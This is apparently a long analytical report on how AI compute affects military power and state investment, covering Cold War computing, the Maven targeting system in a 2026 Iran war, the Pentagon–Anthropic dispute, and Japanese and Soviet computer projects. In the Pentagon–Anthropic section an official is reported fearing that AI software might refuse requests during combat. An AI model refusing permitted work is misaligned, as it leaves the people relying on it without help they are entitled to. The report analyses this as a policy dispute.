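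Even a much better sensor would not make the ocean transparent, because the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance. A sensor ten times as sensitive detects the same submarine only about 2.2 times as far away, provided that background noise doesn't hide the signal. To watch 10 million square kilometres, a navy would need about 3.2 million sensors with a range of one kilometre, about 690,000 sensors ten times as sensitive, or about 32,000 sensors a thousand times as sensitive. Research determines how many sensors the navy needs, but the navy still has to build, place and power them and collect their signals.

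Testing and manufacture also limit the benefit of faster research. If a new sensor takes 10 years of research, 5 of testing and 10 of production, it enters service after 25 years. Making the research ten times as fast cuts the total to 16 years, which makes the whole programme only about 1.6 times as fast. But slow procurement also hurts the country with the submarines. If it needs 20 years to design and build replacements, they would have been ready five years before the sensors at the old pace of research, but would now arrive four years after them.

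### Cold War computers and nuclear weapons

The Soviet Union matched the American nuclear arsenal with much worse computers. Western specialists usually put the Soviet lag in computing at five to ten years, and more for the fastest machines. In 1976 the Los Alamos weapons laboratory received the first Cray-1 supercomputer, which could perform up to 160 million operations a second. The BESM-6, a mainstay of Soviet science since the late 1960s, performed about one million, and Soviet factories were still making it. By common estimates, the Soviet Union had more nuclear warheads than the United States in 1978.

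Spies gave the Soviet Union the design of an early American bomb, which saved years of work. The Soviet government then put enormous resources into its weapons programme and carried out more than 700 nuclear tests, which could settle questions that its computers could not. Its engineers also built very large missiles, so their warheads did not have to be as small and light as American ones.

Designing nuclear weapons took little computing by modern standards. The designers of the first atomic bombs used desk calculators and punched-card machines. The basic designs of present US warheads date from before 1992, when the country stopped nuclear testing. A single Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 34 trillion high-precision operations a second, about 200,000 times as many as the Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer.

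American reviews of supercomputer export controls in the 1990s similarly concluded that a country could design a basic bomb without advanced computers, and that faster machines were most useful to countries that already had test results to check their simulations against. Supercomputers became more important once testing stopped, because laboratories had to predict how ageing or modified warheads would behave.

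The Cold War is a weaker guide to other weapons. A country that can destroy its enemy gains little from a better warhead, but a better sensor or guidance system can keep adding to its advantage. Soviet commanders worried much more about electronics in conventional war. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, warned publicly that new precision weapons were approaching nuclear weapons in effectiveness. A compute gap may therefore leave nuclear parity intact but matter a great deal in a conventional war.

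### Maven and the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. American commanders chose targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the software combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems.

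Maven uses inference compute at several stages. Image-recognition models search pictures for possible targets. Anthropic's Claude, part of the system since late 2024, summarises documents and helps commanders list targets by type and importance. The software then suggests which unit should attack, from where and with what weapon. After a strike, it can use damage reports to produce a new target list within minutes.

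American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 American strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. By July the American commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was "mostly exhausted".

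Yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers that used the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". With ten times the compute, American forces might have reached the end of their target list sooner, but a government with a longer list still has to work out how to make its enemy give in.

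#### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor says it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Klare says it killed more than 170 people. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, but American officials have told several news organisations that US forces carried out the strike.

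The school had once been part of a naval base. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that satellite images show a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a program with no link to the official target database. According to The Decoder, officials reviewed the building several times without updating the database, and the images they used were seven years old.

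Accounts differ on what part AI played. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who say the base was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades. They say AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, because even an internet search turned up the school. Klare reports a preliminary military assessment that the school got onto an AI-generated target list without enough human supervision, but also quotes officials who blame human error. The accounts are compatible if people entered the wrong information years ago and software later proposed the site as a target, but only the Pentagon's findings could settle the question.

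A human error can still become more dangerous when software speeds up the steps that follow it. Checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each takes 500 hours, or a full working day for more than 60 people. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up errors that come from unchallenged assumptions, and that militaries rarely ask for tools to prevent them. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has since tightened its procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

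#### Was compute the limit?

The Pentagon has not published how much compute Maven used, but a rough calculation suggests that it needed little. Suppose a language model processed a million tokens, or several long books' worth of text, about each target. At 340 targets a day, that is 340 million tokens. In the British government's hacking test of December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2.30 per million tokens. At that price, the daily total would cost less than $800.

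Searching a whole country for new targets takes more computing, but not much more. Iran covers about 1.65 million square kilometres, so satellite images of the whole country at half-metre resolution contain about 6.6 trillion pixels. A typical image-recognition model needs very roughly 250,000 operations per pixel, or about 1.65 × 10¹⁸ operations in all. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do this in a little over an hour. A model that needed a thousand times as much computation could finish in the same time on a thousand H100s.

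Analyzing continuous video from many drones would take even more compute, and a country with more compute could study the video more closely. But it would first need enough drones and satellites to collect the video. In Minab, the missing fact was already in an American computer, so the military needed a link between two databases more than it needed extra chips.

### Seeing traps several moves ahead

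Planning could depend on compute more directly. Pruet and colleagues define a planner's horizon as the number of successive decisions whose consequences it can reliably evaluate. A side with a long enough horizon can lure its opponent into a plan that looks good for the first few steps and turns bad only later, and the opponent will not recognise the trap.

For example, an army moves its fuel to a port near the front, which saves three days on every delivery. Its enemy withdraws from the area, apparently in weakness. The army then sends forward a brigade that depends on the port, and the enemy mines the harbour, leaving the brigade without fuel. Planners need to look four moves ahead to see this danger, because after three moves the army has shorter supply lines, a retreating enemy and a brigade in a better position.

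The link between compute and advantage is therefore uneven. A planner who considers b options at each step has to examine b^d sequences to look d moves ahead, so ten times the compute adds

$$\Delta d = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln b}$$

moves. With ten options at each step, it adds exactly one, and with 30 options only about two thirds of a move. Software that discards bad options early can look further. One extra move is useless if the next trap is five moves away, but it can decide a campaign if the planner could previously see three moves ahead and the trap is at the fourth.

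Games provide strong evidence that looking further ahead helps. Computers surpassed the best human players at chess and later at Go, partly by searching many possible continuations. There is much less evidence from settings that resemble war. Pruet and colleagues cite two works on planning depth and traps. One studies laboratory games between people, and the other studies language models solving puzzles.

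War also differs from chess because planners do not know all the pieces or rules. A planning program that predicts each move correctly 90% of the time has a 66% chance of predicting four moves in a row, 35% for ten and 12% for twenty. More compute lets the program examine longer sequences, but does not by itself improve its predictions. The enemy may also do something that was not among the options the program examined.

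Research for the US Air Force points to the same difficulty. Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) found in *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* that military command differs greatly from the games developers use to demonstrate AI. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues explored AI planning of air missions in simulations. They warn that small choices in how software scores success can drastically change its behaviour, and that faster simulations may be less realistic. A deep search of an inaccurate simulation would miss some real traps and find false ones.

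The traps argument is most plausible where the facts are known and the rules are fairly fixed, as in parts of logistics. A planner there can count trucks, ports and fuel, and test a plan against records of earlier deliveries.

### Computing at the front

Most of a country's AI compute is in large data centres, but soldiers often work without a reliable connection to one. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Captain Kyle Dotterrer points out that a model that runs well in a Virginia data centre is useless on a ship or aircraft that cannot connect to it. An enemy can jam radio links, and some vehicles avoid transmitting so that they don't reveal their position.

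Models in the field have to be small because power is scarce. An H100 can draw 700 watts. A 200 watt-hour battery, which is large for a small drone, would power an H100 for about 17 minutes if the propellers used no power. Engineers therefore use much weaker chips and models that do one job well.

AI can be useful in war without much compute. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes Ukrainian drones that a pilot steers towards a target from outside the range of Russian jamming. Software on the drone then locks onto the target in the camera image and guides the drone the rest of the way, so jamming the radio link no longer stops it. Expensive weapons have used this technique since the 1970s. Ukraine gained by putting it on large numbers of cheap drones, which took little compute by data-centre standards.

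A large national stock of chips still helps, since developers can use big models to train small ones and test them in simulation. But a rival with far fewer data centres can do the same for a narrow task. Grossman, of the University of Chicago, and Goldman, of the US National Security Agency, argue that a good-enough model built on well-understood data is more useful to a military than the newest model. They consider the lack of good data from warfare a fundamental limit.

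### People, procedures and munitions

Adoption capacity is an organisation's ability to change its people, procedures and equipment to use a new technology. Several officials whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed considered it decisive. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone sitting before a feast with their jaw wired shut.

A country can lose the military advantage of better AI models if its forces adopt them slowly. Suppose that country A's best models are seven months ahead of country B's, but A's forces take 18 months to bring a new model into service and B's take six. B's forces then have the better models, equal to those A developed 13 months ago, while A's forces use models from 18 months ago. The Pentagon now aims to have commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. Dotterrer argues that China's system for moving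 civilian technology into the military is built to compete on adoption speed, though this describes the system's design more than any proven results.

Commanders also need people who understand both AI and war, and extra chips would not replace them. The US Army trains officers in machine learning and created a career track for them in December 2025. Yet officers in its AI Scholars programme have had worse promotion prospects than the rest of the army because they miss assignments required for promotion. According to the Modern War Institute, technology companies also offer people with these skills six- and seven-figure salaries.

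Finding more targets helps only if a force has the weapons to strike them. A force with 5,000 long-range missiles that fires one at each of 340 targets a day runs out in about 15 days. If better software finds ten times as many targets, the force must choose among them more carefully or run out sooner. AI could help factories make missiles faster, but expanding a missile plant takes years and requires machinery, explosives and trained workers.

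### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can use privately owned chips and models only if their owners consent or the law lets it compel them. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested this in 2026.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two sides later failed to agree on how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by contractors on Pentagon work.

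Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the Pentagon's argument that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk to national security (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

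Each side can point to a real danger. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has said he was alarmed that software might fail or refuse a request during combat, leaving troops exposed. Anthropic could answer that a company with no say over how the military uses its models cannot prevent uses it believes to be unsafe.

The dispute limited what the military could do with one of the best models, even though the country lost no chips, so a count of national compute would miss its effect. The United States could reduce the disruption because it has several leading developers, and Klare reports that the Pentagon turned to OpenAI and others to replace Anthropic. A country with one leading developer would have had fewer options. Even with several, the military has to test each replacement and retrain its users, which adds to what Pruet and colleagues call Compute Mobilization Latency.

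### RAND's four competitions

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a report by the American research organisation RAND, examines how AI could change war if human brainpower were no longer scarce. It divides war into contests between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber attack and defence. It recommends that American forces use AI to support large numbers of weapons, deception, local initiative and resilience to cyber attack.

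The case for numbers rests on a model from the First World War, Lanchester's square law. It applies when every unit can fire at any enemy unit. A force's fighting strength is then

$$S = qN^2$$

where N is the number of units and q is the quality of each. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* gives RAND's example of 300 excellent robotic fighters against 950 simpler ones. If each excellent fighter is nine times as lethal, the smaller force has a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the larger one 950² = 902,500. The larger force wins and has about 300 aircraft left.

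By this formula, a country could offset software that made each enemy aircraft ten times as effective by fielding 3.2 times as many aircraft. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a simple robotic fighter would. For the same money, a country could field 4.7 times as many robotic fighters, enough to offset a 22-fold difference in quality. The formula assumes that all aircraft can find and reach each other, which they can't in real battles. Still, it suggests that a country with strong factories could make up for weaker AI, as long as that AI was good enough to fly the aircraft.

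RAND doubts that AI will lift the fog of war in the contest between hiding and finding forces. Armies could use it to coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements so that an enemy's sensors produce a confusing picture. War on the Rocks published an earlier version of this idea, called "fog of war machines".

Hiding can take little effort because the work of combining sensor reports grows very quickly with the number of objects detected. Suppose three sensors each detect the same ten objects, and an analyst must work out which reports belong to the same object. There are (10!)², or about 13 trillion, ways to match the reports. One decoy that all three sensors detect multiplies that number by 121. Good software does not try every combination, but no known method is guaranteed to solve every large problem of this type quickly. More compute also cannot supply information that no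 sensor has collected.

RAND expects armies to keep giving local commanders a general aim and letting them decide how to achieve it, because units at the front know things that headquarters does not. It thinks AI could eventually favour defenders in the cyber contest by helping programmers write software with fewer flaws. RAND considers reorganising the armed forces at least as hard as acquiring the technology across all four contests.

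### Could a shortage of data centres lose a war?

David Deptula, a retired American general who heads the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, argues that future wars will go to the side that can sense, decide and act faster, and that this takes huge quantities of data and the computers to train AI on them (reported in Ma, 2026, *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*). He thinks that a shortfall in storage and computing capacity "could be catastrophic". He was writing in defence of data centres that many Americans do not want near their homes.

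Akram-Boshar (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* that the US government used a similar argument in court, defending a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's company by pointing out that the military had used the company's AI in strikes on Iran. This shows that the military uses commercial models, but not that it would have lacked compute without that data centre.

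Deptula is right that a modern military cannot do without computing, and its needs could grow far beyond those of the Iran war. Suppose a military ran 100,000 AI agents day and night on intelligence, logistics and planning, each with the equivalent of one H100 to itself. That would take less than 1% of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents in the United States at the end of 2025, or about 5% of China's 2 million, so either country could do it. Running 2 million agents would take 13% of the US chips but all of China's.

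## The cost of investing in the wrong kind of AI

The opportunity cost of an investment is the value of the best alternative that it rules out. When a state backs one kind of AI, it diverts money, electricity, engineers and years of work from other technologies. Japan chose the wrong approach in the 1980s but lost little money. The Soviet Union put hundreds of thousands of people to work copying IBM's computers and still fell further behind, though the effort gave Soviet users far more computers than they had ever had.

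### What a state gives up

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and their chips, according to Brookings. That is about 2% of US GDP. Pruet and colleagues put the Pentagon's 2025 budget for research, development and testing at about $140 billion. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research at American universities, gets about $9 billion a year, roughly what the four companies planned to spend every five days. These figures compare only the scale of spending, since data centres are not research projects.

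Private companies chose to spend the $650 billion, and the American government cannot redirect it. If Microsoft cancelled a data centre, the money might go to shareholders instead of a fusion laboratory. Investors bear most of the loss if a private investment fails. The government does control public research money, tax breaks and many permits. Since private companies are already investing heavily in frontier models, it could use public money to fund alternatives in case they are wrong. Kyle Chan of Brookings, who testified to Congress in April 2026, recommends giving university researchers large-scale compute for long-term work that may never pay off commercially.

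Private investments in AI still use electricity and equipment that other people need. Chan cites an International Energy Agency forecast that American data centres will use 426 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, an average of 49 gigawatts and about 9% of the country's total. Transformers and high-voltage equipment are already in short supply, so a data centre and a new factory may compete for the same ones. China gives up less because it added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, although about 80% of that was solar and wind, which on average produce much less than their full capacity.

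A country can add power plants more easily than engineers. A researcher who spends ten years on language models cannot spend those years on batteries or new kinds of AI. Chan also notes that American AI companies now share less of their best research, so university scientists learn less from the work that attracts much of the talent.

### Four ways to be wrong

The most obvious mistake is to choose a technical approach that fails. In the 1950s Soviet engineers favoured analog computers, which represent numbers as voltages or currents, over digital ones, which represent them as codes. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, considers this a reasonable choice at the time. Analog machines were usually simpler to build, they could solve the equations engineers needed, and Soviet industry was good at making them. But they were poorly suited to storing and sorting text, and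 American companies soon found much more use for computers in payrolls, stock lists and other office records than in engineering.

A state can also choose the right technology but spend too much on improving it and too little on spreading its use. Suppose today's AI models raise a firm's output by 5% and a fifth of firms use them, so that national output rises by 1%. A better model that raises each user's output by 6% would increase the national gain to 1.2%, while getting two fifths of firms to use the existing model would increase it to 2%. Pruet and colleagues see a precedent in the first electric factories, whose owners replaced a central engine with an electric one. Large gains came later, when they redesigned the factories around many small motors.

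Even a good investment in AI can turn out badly if it is made too early. At the rate AI chips have been improving, a government that spends $10 billion on them three years before it needs them could have bought the same processing for about $4.6 billion by waiting. A whole approach to AI can also come too early. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto showed that a large neural network, the kind of system behind today's AI, could recognise images far better than earlier programs. The team expected to improve its results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". A government that had put everything into large neural networks in 1982 would have picked the winning approach, but it would have waited decades for computers fast enough to show it.

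The last mistake is to invest too little in something that works. IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400 series of transistor computers between 1960 and 1963. The comparable Soviet M-220 appeared only in late 1964, and Przhijalkovskiy, in *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, counts 502 machines across the M-220 and its successor. Goodman concludes that the Soviet military could have had better transistor computers sooner if it had asked for them, and that it must have decided not to. Underinvestment is easy to miss because it leaves no failed project or empty building to investigate.

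### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason. The country had mostly followed American and British computer designs until then, and the ministry wanted original research that would make Japan a leader.

The project relied on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. For example, given that Aiko is Ben's mother, that Ben is Chie's father, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer could conclude that Aiko is Chie's grandparent. Several processors can check different rules at the same time, so the planners expected large numbers of them to make such programs very fast. They wanted a machine that could perform 100 million to 1 billion logical steps a second, at a time when a typical workstation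 performed about 100,000.

Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project cost about ¥54 billion over 11 years, according to IPSJ, the country's computing society. Its engineers built five models of the machine, one with 512 processors, and wrote a database system, a legal reasoning program and a theorem prover. The machines worked, but hardly anybody wanted to buy them.

One reason was that ordinary processors improved much faster than the planners had expected. Manufacturers sold them in large numbers and could afford to redesign them often, so cheap workstations soon outperformed specialised machines. The project's software also gave up much of the automatic search that had made logic programming attractive. A normal logic program that reaches a dead end goes back and tries another rule, but this is difficult when hundreds of processors are working at once, so the project's languages made each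 choice final.

Japan's direct financial loss was small. The project cost about ¥5 billion a year, while the country's electronics and communications industry spent about ¥2,150 billion on research and development in 1990. IBM's 1982 research budget was about seven times the cost of the entire project. The more serious loss was probably the time of some of Japan's best computer scientists, who worked on logic machines while personal computers, graphical interfaces and the internet changed the industry.

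Japan also trained a generation of researchers and learned a lot about programming many processors at once. Its bet on parallel hardware was correct in the long run, but Japan was not in a position to profit from it. An Nvidia H100 has more than 16,000 arithmetic units, though each is far simpler than one of the project's 512 processors. The video game market paid for such chips, and the AI that runs on them learns from examples instead of following written rules.

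The project also influenced spending in other countries. The US Department of Defense launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, largely in response, and spent $1 billion on it over ten years, about three times what Japan spent. Britain and the European Community started programmes of their own. Some of this money paid for useful work, but the governments had reacted to an expected Japanese lead in AI that never appeared.

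### The Soviet copy of IBM's System/360

By the mid-1960s Soviet factories were making many kinds of computer that could not run each other's programs. Users often had to write their own software and repair their own machines, and these repairs made even computers of the same model incompatible. Meanwhile, IBM had introduced the System/360, a family of small and large computers that could all run the same programs. A company that outgrew its machine could buy a bigger one and keep its software.

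In January 1967 a Soviet commission recommended adopting the architecture of IBM's System/360, meaning its instructions and the way it organised data. According to Przhijalkovskiy's account on computer-museum.ru, the main aim was to use IBM's software. The commission's chairman, Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, later reported that Soviet software was at about the American level of 1960. Tests had also shown that programs for the IBM design needed between a third and two thirds as much memory as programs for Soviet designs.

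In 1969 Bashir Rameev, a deputy chief designer, proposed switching from the IBM design to a similar one made by the European companies ICL and Siemens. Their machines were easier to get, and the companies were willing to help. Opponents answered that IBM had better software and that a change would waste two years of planning. The government kept the IBM design, and Rameev left the project.

The Soviet Union and its allies named the new family of computers Ryad, the Russian word for "row" or "series". They assigned it 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 other workers at 70 plants. A Soviet planning official suggested that 12,000 to 15,000 machines would be available between 1971 and 1975. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) estimates that the allies made about 1,700. The Soviet share was worth 937 million roubles, about a tenth of what the country's computer industry produced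 in those years.

Copying saved less work than the planners had hoped. East Germany took IBM equipment apart and measured its circuits, and still needed at least 7,000 person-years of scientific and engineering work to produce a prototype. IBM's lowest-level software depended on the exact speed of IBM's circuits, so Soviet programmers had to rewrite it. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) reports that Western experts thought copying IBM's operating systems took about as long as IBM had needed to write them. Young programmers also disliked the tedious work of adapting someone else's code.

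The gap between Soviet and Western computers grew while the Soviet Union copied Western designs. The CIA estimated the gap at about seven years in the mid-1970s, and expected that in the late 1980s Soviet users would have general-purpose computers comparable to Western models from the early 1970s. A country that waits for a foreign product to succeed before copying it starts years late, and changing direction becomes harder as its users accumulate software for the copied design.

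However, the chips were probably a bigger problem than the choice of architecture. In the early 1970s, Polish engineers built a Ryad computer with American-designed chips from Texas Instruments. It had the same architecture as the Soviet models, but Przhijalkovskiy reports that its processor, memory and data channels fitted into one cabinet, while two comparable Soviet models needed three. The Soviet copies of these chips performed half as well. Przhijalkovskiy had a reason to blame the chips, because he was chief designer of the Ryad family from 1977 to 1990 and had supported the IBM design, but the Polish machine is still evidence for his view.

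Two Soviet policies added to the damage, and a different computer architecture would not have changed either. The Ministry of Defence supervised the designs and required every machine to withstand heavy shocks, which made the computers heavier and more expensive. The ministry bought at most a fifth of them, so civilian customers paid for durability they did not need. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) reports that officials also restricted access to computers because they feared people would use them against the government.

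The Soviet Union also gained a lot from the project. Przhijalkovskiy counts 16,919 Soviet and Bulgarian machines by 1997, compared with 3,906 of the most common earlier family, the Minsk. By 1979 Ryad models made up about 72% of all Soviet computers. Users got shared software, central maintenance and training, along with disk storage and printers they had previously lacked. A home-grown design might have preserved more original research, but the best Soviet scientific computer, the BESM-6, was much less powerful than the leading American machine of its time, and the country built only 454. For a state that badly needed ordinary office computers, copying a proven design may have been a reasonable choice that poor chips then spoiled.

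### The American and Chinese bets

American companies put most of their AI investment into frontier models and the data centres that run them. The main argument for this is that one general model can improve many kinds of work. Pruet and colleagues point out that models have tended to get better at mathematics, programming and writing at the same time. If that continues, the first country to cross one important threshold will also be the first to cross many others. The mathematical proofs and hacking results of 2026 support this argument, because both came from general-purpose models.

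The return on investment still depends on how much compute the next thresholds in AI capability require. Pruet and colleagues cite an economic model by Epoch AI in which the world's productivity doubles in three years. The model assumes that AI able to do most human work needs a training run no more than 2,500 times as large as the biggest so far. If the true figure is much higher, today's chips will be obsolete before anyone builds such a system.

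China spreads its effort more widely. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers see AI mainly as a way to improve manufacturing, health care, research and government services. This is partly a choice and partly a result of having fewer chips and less capital. DeepSeek and Alibaba also say they want to build AI as capable as people, so this is not a uniform national plan.

Chinese developers make their models cheaper to run in several ways. One is quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely. A model stored in 4 bits per parameter needs a quarter of the memory of one stored in 16, although too little precision makes its answers worse. Another is to reduce the number of comparisons a model makes between tokens in long texts. A standard model compares every token with all the earlier ones, which takes about 5 billion comparisons for a text of 100,000 tokens. Comparing each token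 with only 2,000 selected earlier ones cuts this to about 200 million, plus the work of selecting them. DeepSeek developed a method of this kind, and Z.ai adopted it.

These methods have helped Chinese models reach more users. Chan reports that developers download Chinese models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, more often than American ones. Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service because it is fast and cheap. But downloads bring in little money. Rivals can also benefit from investment in efficiency, since American developers can use any method that Chinese laboratories publish.

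The evidence for China's bet on robots is mixed. China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world's total, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most of them repeat fixed movements and use little AI, but Chinese companies have gained suppliers and experience from them. Humanoid robots are newer and much less proven. Unitree, a leading maker, produced just over 5,000 in 2025, and carmakers such as Xiaomi and NIO are still experimenting with them on assembly lines. Chan considers American companies the leaders in self-driving cars and in the models that control robots, but doubts that they could match China's factories in production.

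China has made costly mistakes with data centres too. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that companies and local governments had announced more than 500 AI data centre projects in the previous two years. It cited Chinese media reports that as much as 80% of the new capacity was unused. Many investors had little experience of computing and expected demand from companies training their own models. After DeepSeek released strong open-weight models, fewer companies wanted to train their own. Demand moved towards running models, which favours sites close to customers and with fast connections, but many of the new data centres were in remote provinces with cheap electricity.

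DeepSeek complained of a shortage of compute in the same year. Both reports can be true, because a laboratory that needs thousands of good, closely connected chips cannot easily use small groups of weaker ones scattered across the country. The 80% figure came from press reports and may also be out of date, since demand for running models has grown quickly. Still, the empty buildings show that a country can waste money on data centres while being short of useful compute.

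### A decision with invented payoffs

The simple example below shows how a state could choose between investing heavily in compute and following a more diversified plan. The payoffs are invented and do not represent money or any other real unit.

| | Compute pays off steeply | Compute does not pay off steeply |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy investment | 10 | 1 |
| Diversified investment | 3 | 4 |

If p is the chance that compute pays off steeply, heavy investment has the higher expected value when

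$$10p + 1(1-p) > 3p + 4(1-p)$$

which is true when p is greater than 0.3. At exactly 30%, both plans have an expected value of 3.7, but the heavy investor ends up with either 10 or 1 and the diversified one with 3 or 4. A government that could not afford a result of 1 would want better odds before it invested heavily.

The threshold moves when the state has other options:

| What changes | New payoff | Heavy investment is better above |
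|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 30% |
| A diversified state can wait and switch later | 7 instead of 3 if returns are steep | 50% |
| A diversified state can copy the leader | 6 instead of 3 if returns are steep | 43% |
| A heavy investor can reuse its hardware | 3 instead of 1 if returns are not steep | 13% |

Waiting is valuable if the state can learn whether returns are steep and still catch up. Most of that value disappears if an early lead keeps growing, as it might with automated AI research. If a late start were worth only 4 instead of 7, the threshold would fall from 50% to 33%. Waiting also requires the state to keep enough engineers and power capacity to switch quickly.

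Copying a modern AI model is much easier than copying a 1960s computer. East German engineers had to manufacture every circuit they copied, while a developer today can download an open-weight model in hours. Chinese models lag only a short time behind the leading ones, which suggests that a payoff of 6 may be too low for a country with good engineers and a reasonable number of chips. But a state can copy only what somebody else has built, so copying stops being an option if every country waits for another to take the risk.

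Heavy investment is safer when the hardware can be reused. The Fifth Generation machines were designed for logic programs, whereas today's AI chips can run almost any neural network. A country that abandoned language models could use its chips to control robots or predict the weather. The chips are less suitable for traditional scientific simulations, which need more precise arithmetic. An H100 runs this arithmetic at only about 3% of the speed it reaches with the less precise arithmetic used for AI. The buildings and power connections can also serve several generations of chips.

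If a small country cannot afford enough compute to reach the steep part of the curve, heavy investment may bring it a payoff of 1 in both cases. The diversified plan is then better for any value of p, and the country would gain more by renting compute, adapting open-weight models and helping its own industries use them.

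## How concentrated compute affects the balance between states

A compute lead is most likely to provoke an attack when a rival expects the lead to bring a sudden and decisive advantage. If the benefits of AI arrive slowly, a trailing state is usually better off waiting. A mistaken fear can be as dangerous as a justified one, because governments act on what they expect a rival's AI to become.

### Gradual, abrupt and narrow gains

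Pruet and colleagues describe a nation that leads in AI and a rival that is permanently behind. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep rough parity, and the rival can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI. If AI improves gradually as resources grow, the rival has little reason to attack, because it can tolerate what it loses by waiting. If AI improves abruptly and soon gives the leader a decisive advantage, the rival may expect to lose more by waiting than by attacking.

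A simple formula shows how the choice depends on the odds. Let q be the chance that the leader gains a decisive advantage, L the loss that the trailing state would then suffer, s the chance that an attack prevents this, and C the cost of attacking, including retaliation. A state that waits has an expected loss of qL. A state that attacks pays C and still has an expected loss of (1 − s)qL, because the attack may fail. Attacking is the better choice only if

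$$s \times q \times L > C$$

The values in this table are invented:

| Situation | s | L | C | Attack pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt gains | 0.5 | 100 | 30 | 60% |
| Gradual gains | 0.5 | 20 | 30 | never |
| Abrupt gains, cheap cyber sabotage | 0.2 | 100 | 5 | 25% |
| Abrupt gains, missile strikes | 0.7 | 100 | 60 | 86% |

With gradual gains, attacking is a mistake even if the leader is certain to pull ahead, because the attack prevents a loss of at most 10 and causes a loss of 30. With abrupt gains, a government would wait if it put q at 50% but attack if it put q at 70%, so a single intelligence report could change its decision. Sabotage that carries small losses for the attacker is worthwhile at a much lower q than missile strikes, which suggests that hacking would begin long before open war.

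Pruet and colleagues also describe "spiky AI", which is extraordinarily good in a few narrow areas, such as hacking. How much a rival loses by falling behind then depends on the area. A leader whose models can break into almost any network could threaten a rival's command systems, but the rival can respond by disconnecting them, which is less damaging than a war. Skill at hacking also makes sabotage easier. Chinese models are only four to seven months behind American ones at hacking, so China could use them to sabotage American data centres unless American models improved the defences faster.

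How large L could be depends mostly on nuclear weapons. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how valuable a prize must be before a first strike on a nuclear rival makes sense:

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the rival's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of the attempt. With I at 10 and D at 1,000, a strike that is 90% likely to succeed is justified only if the prize is worth at least about 120. At a 10% chance of success, the prize must be worth at least 9,100. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore deter one. The paper argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, has no such deterrent, because the winner would dominate the loser in every field.

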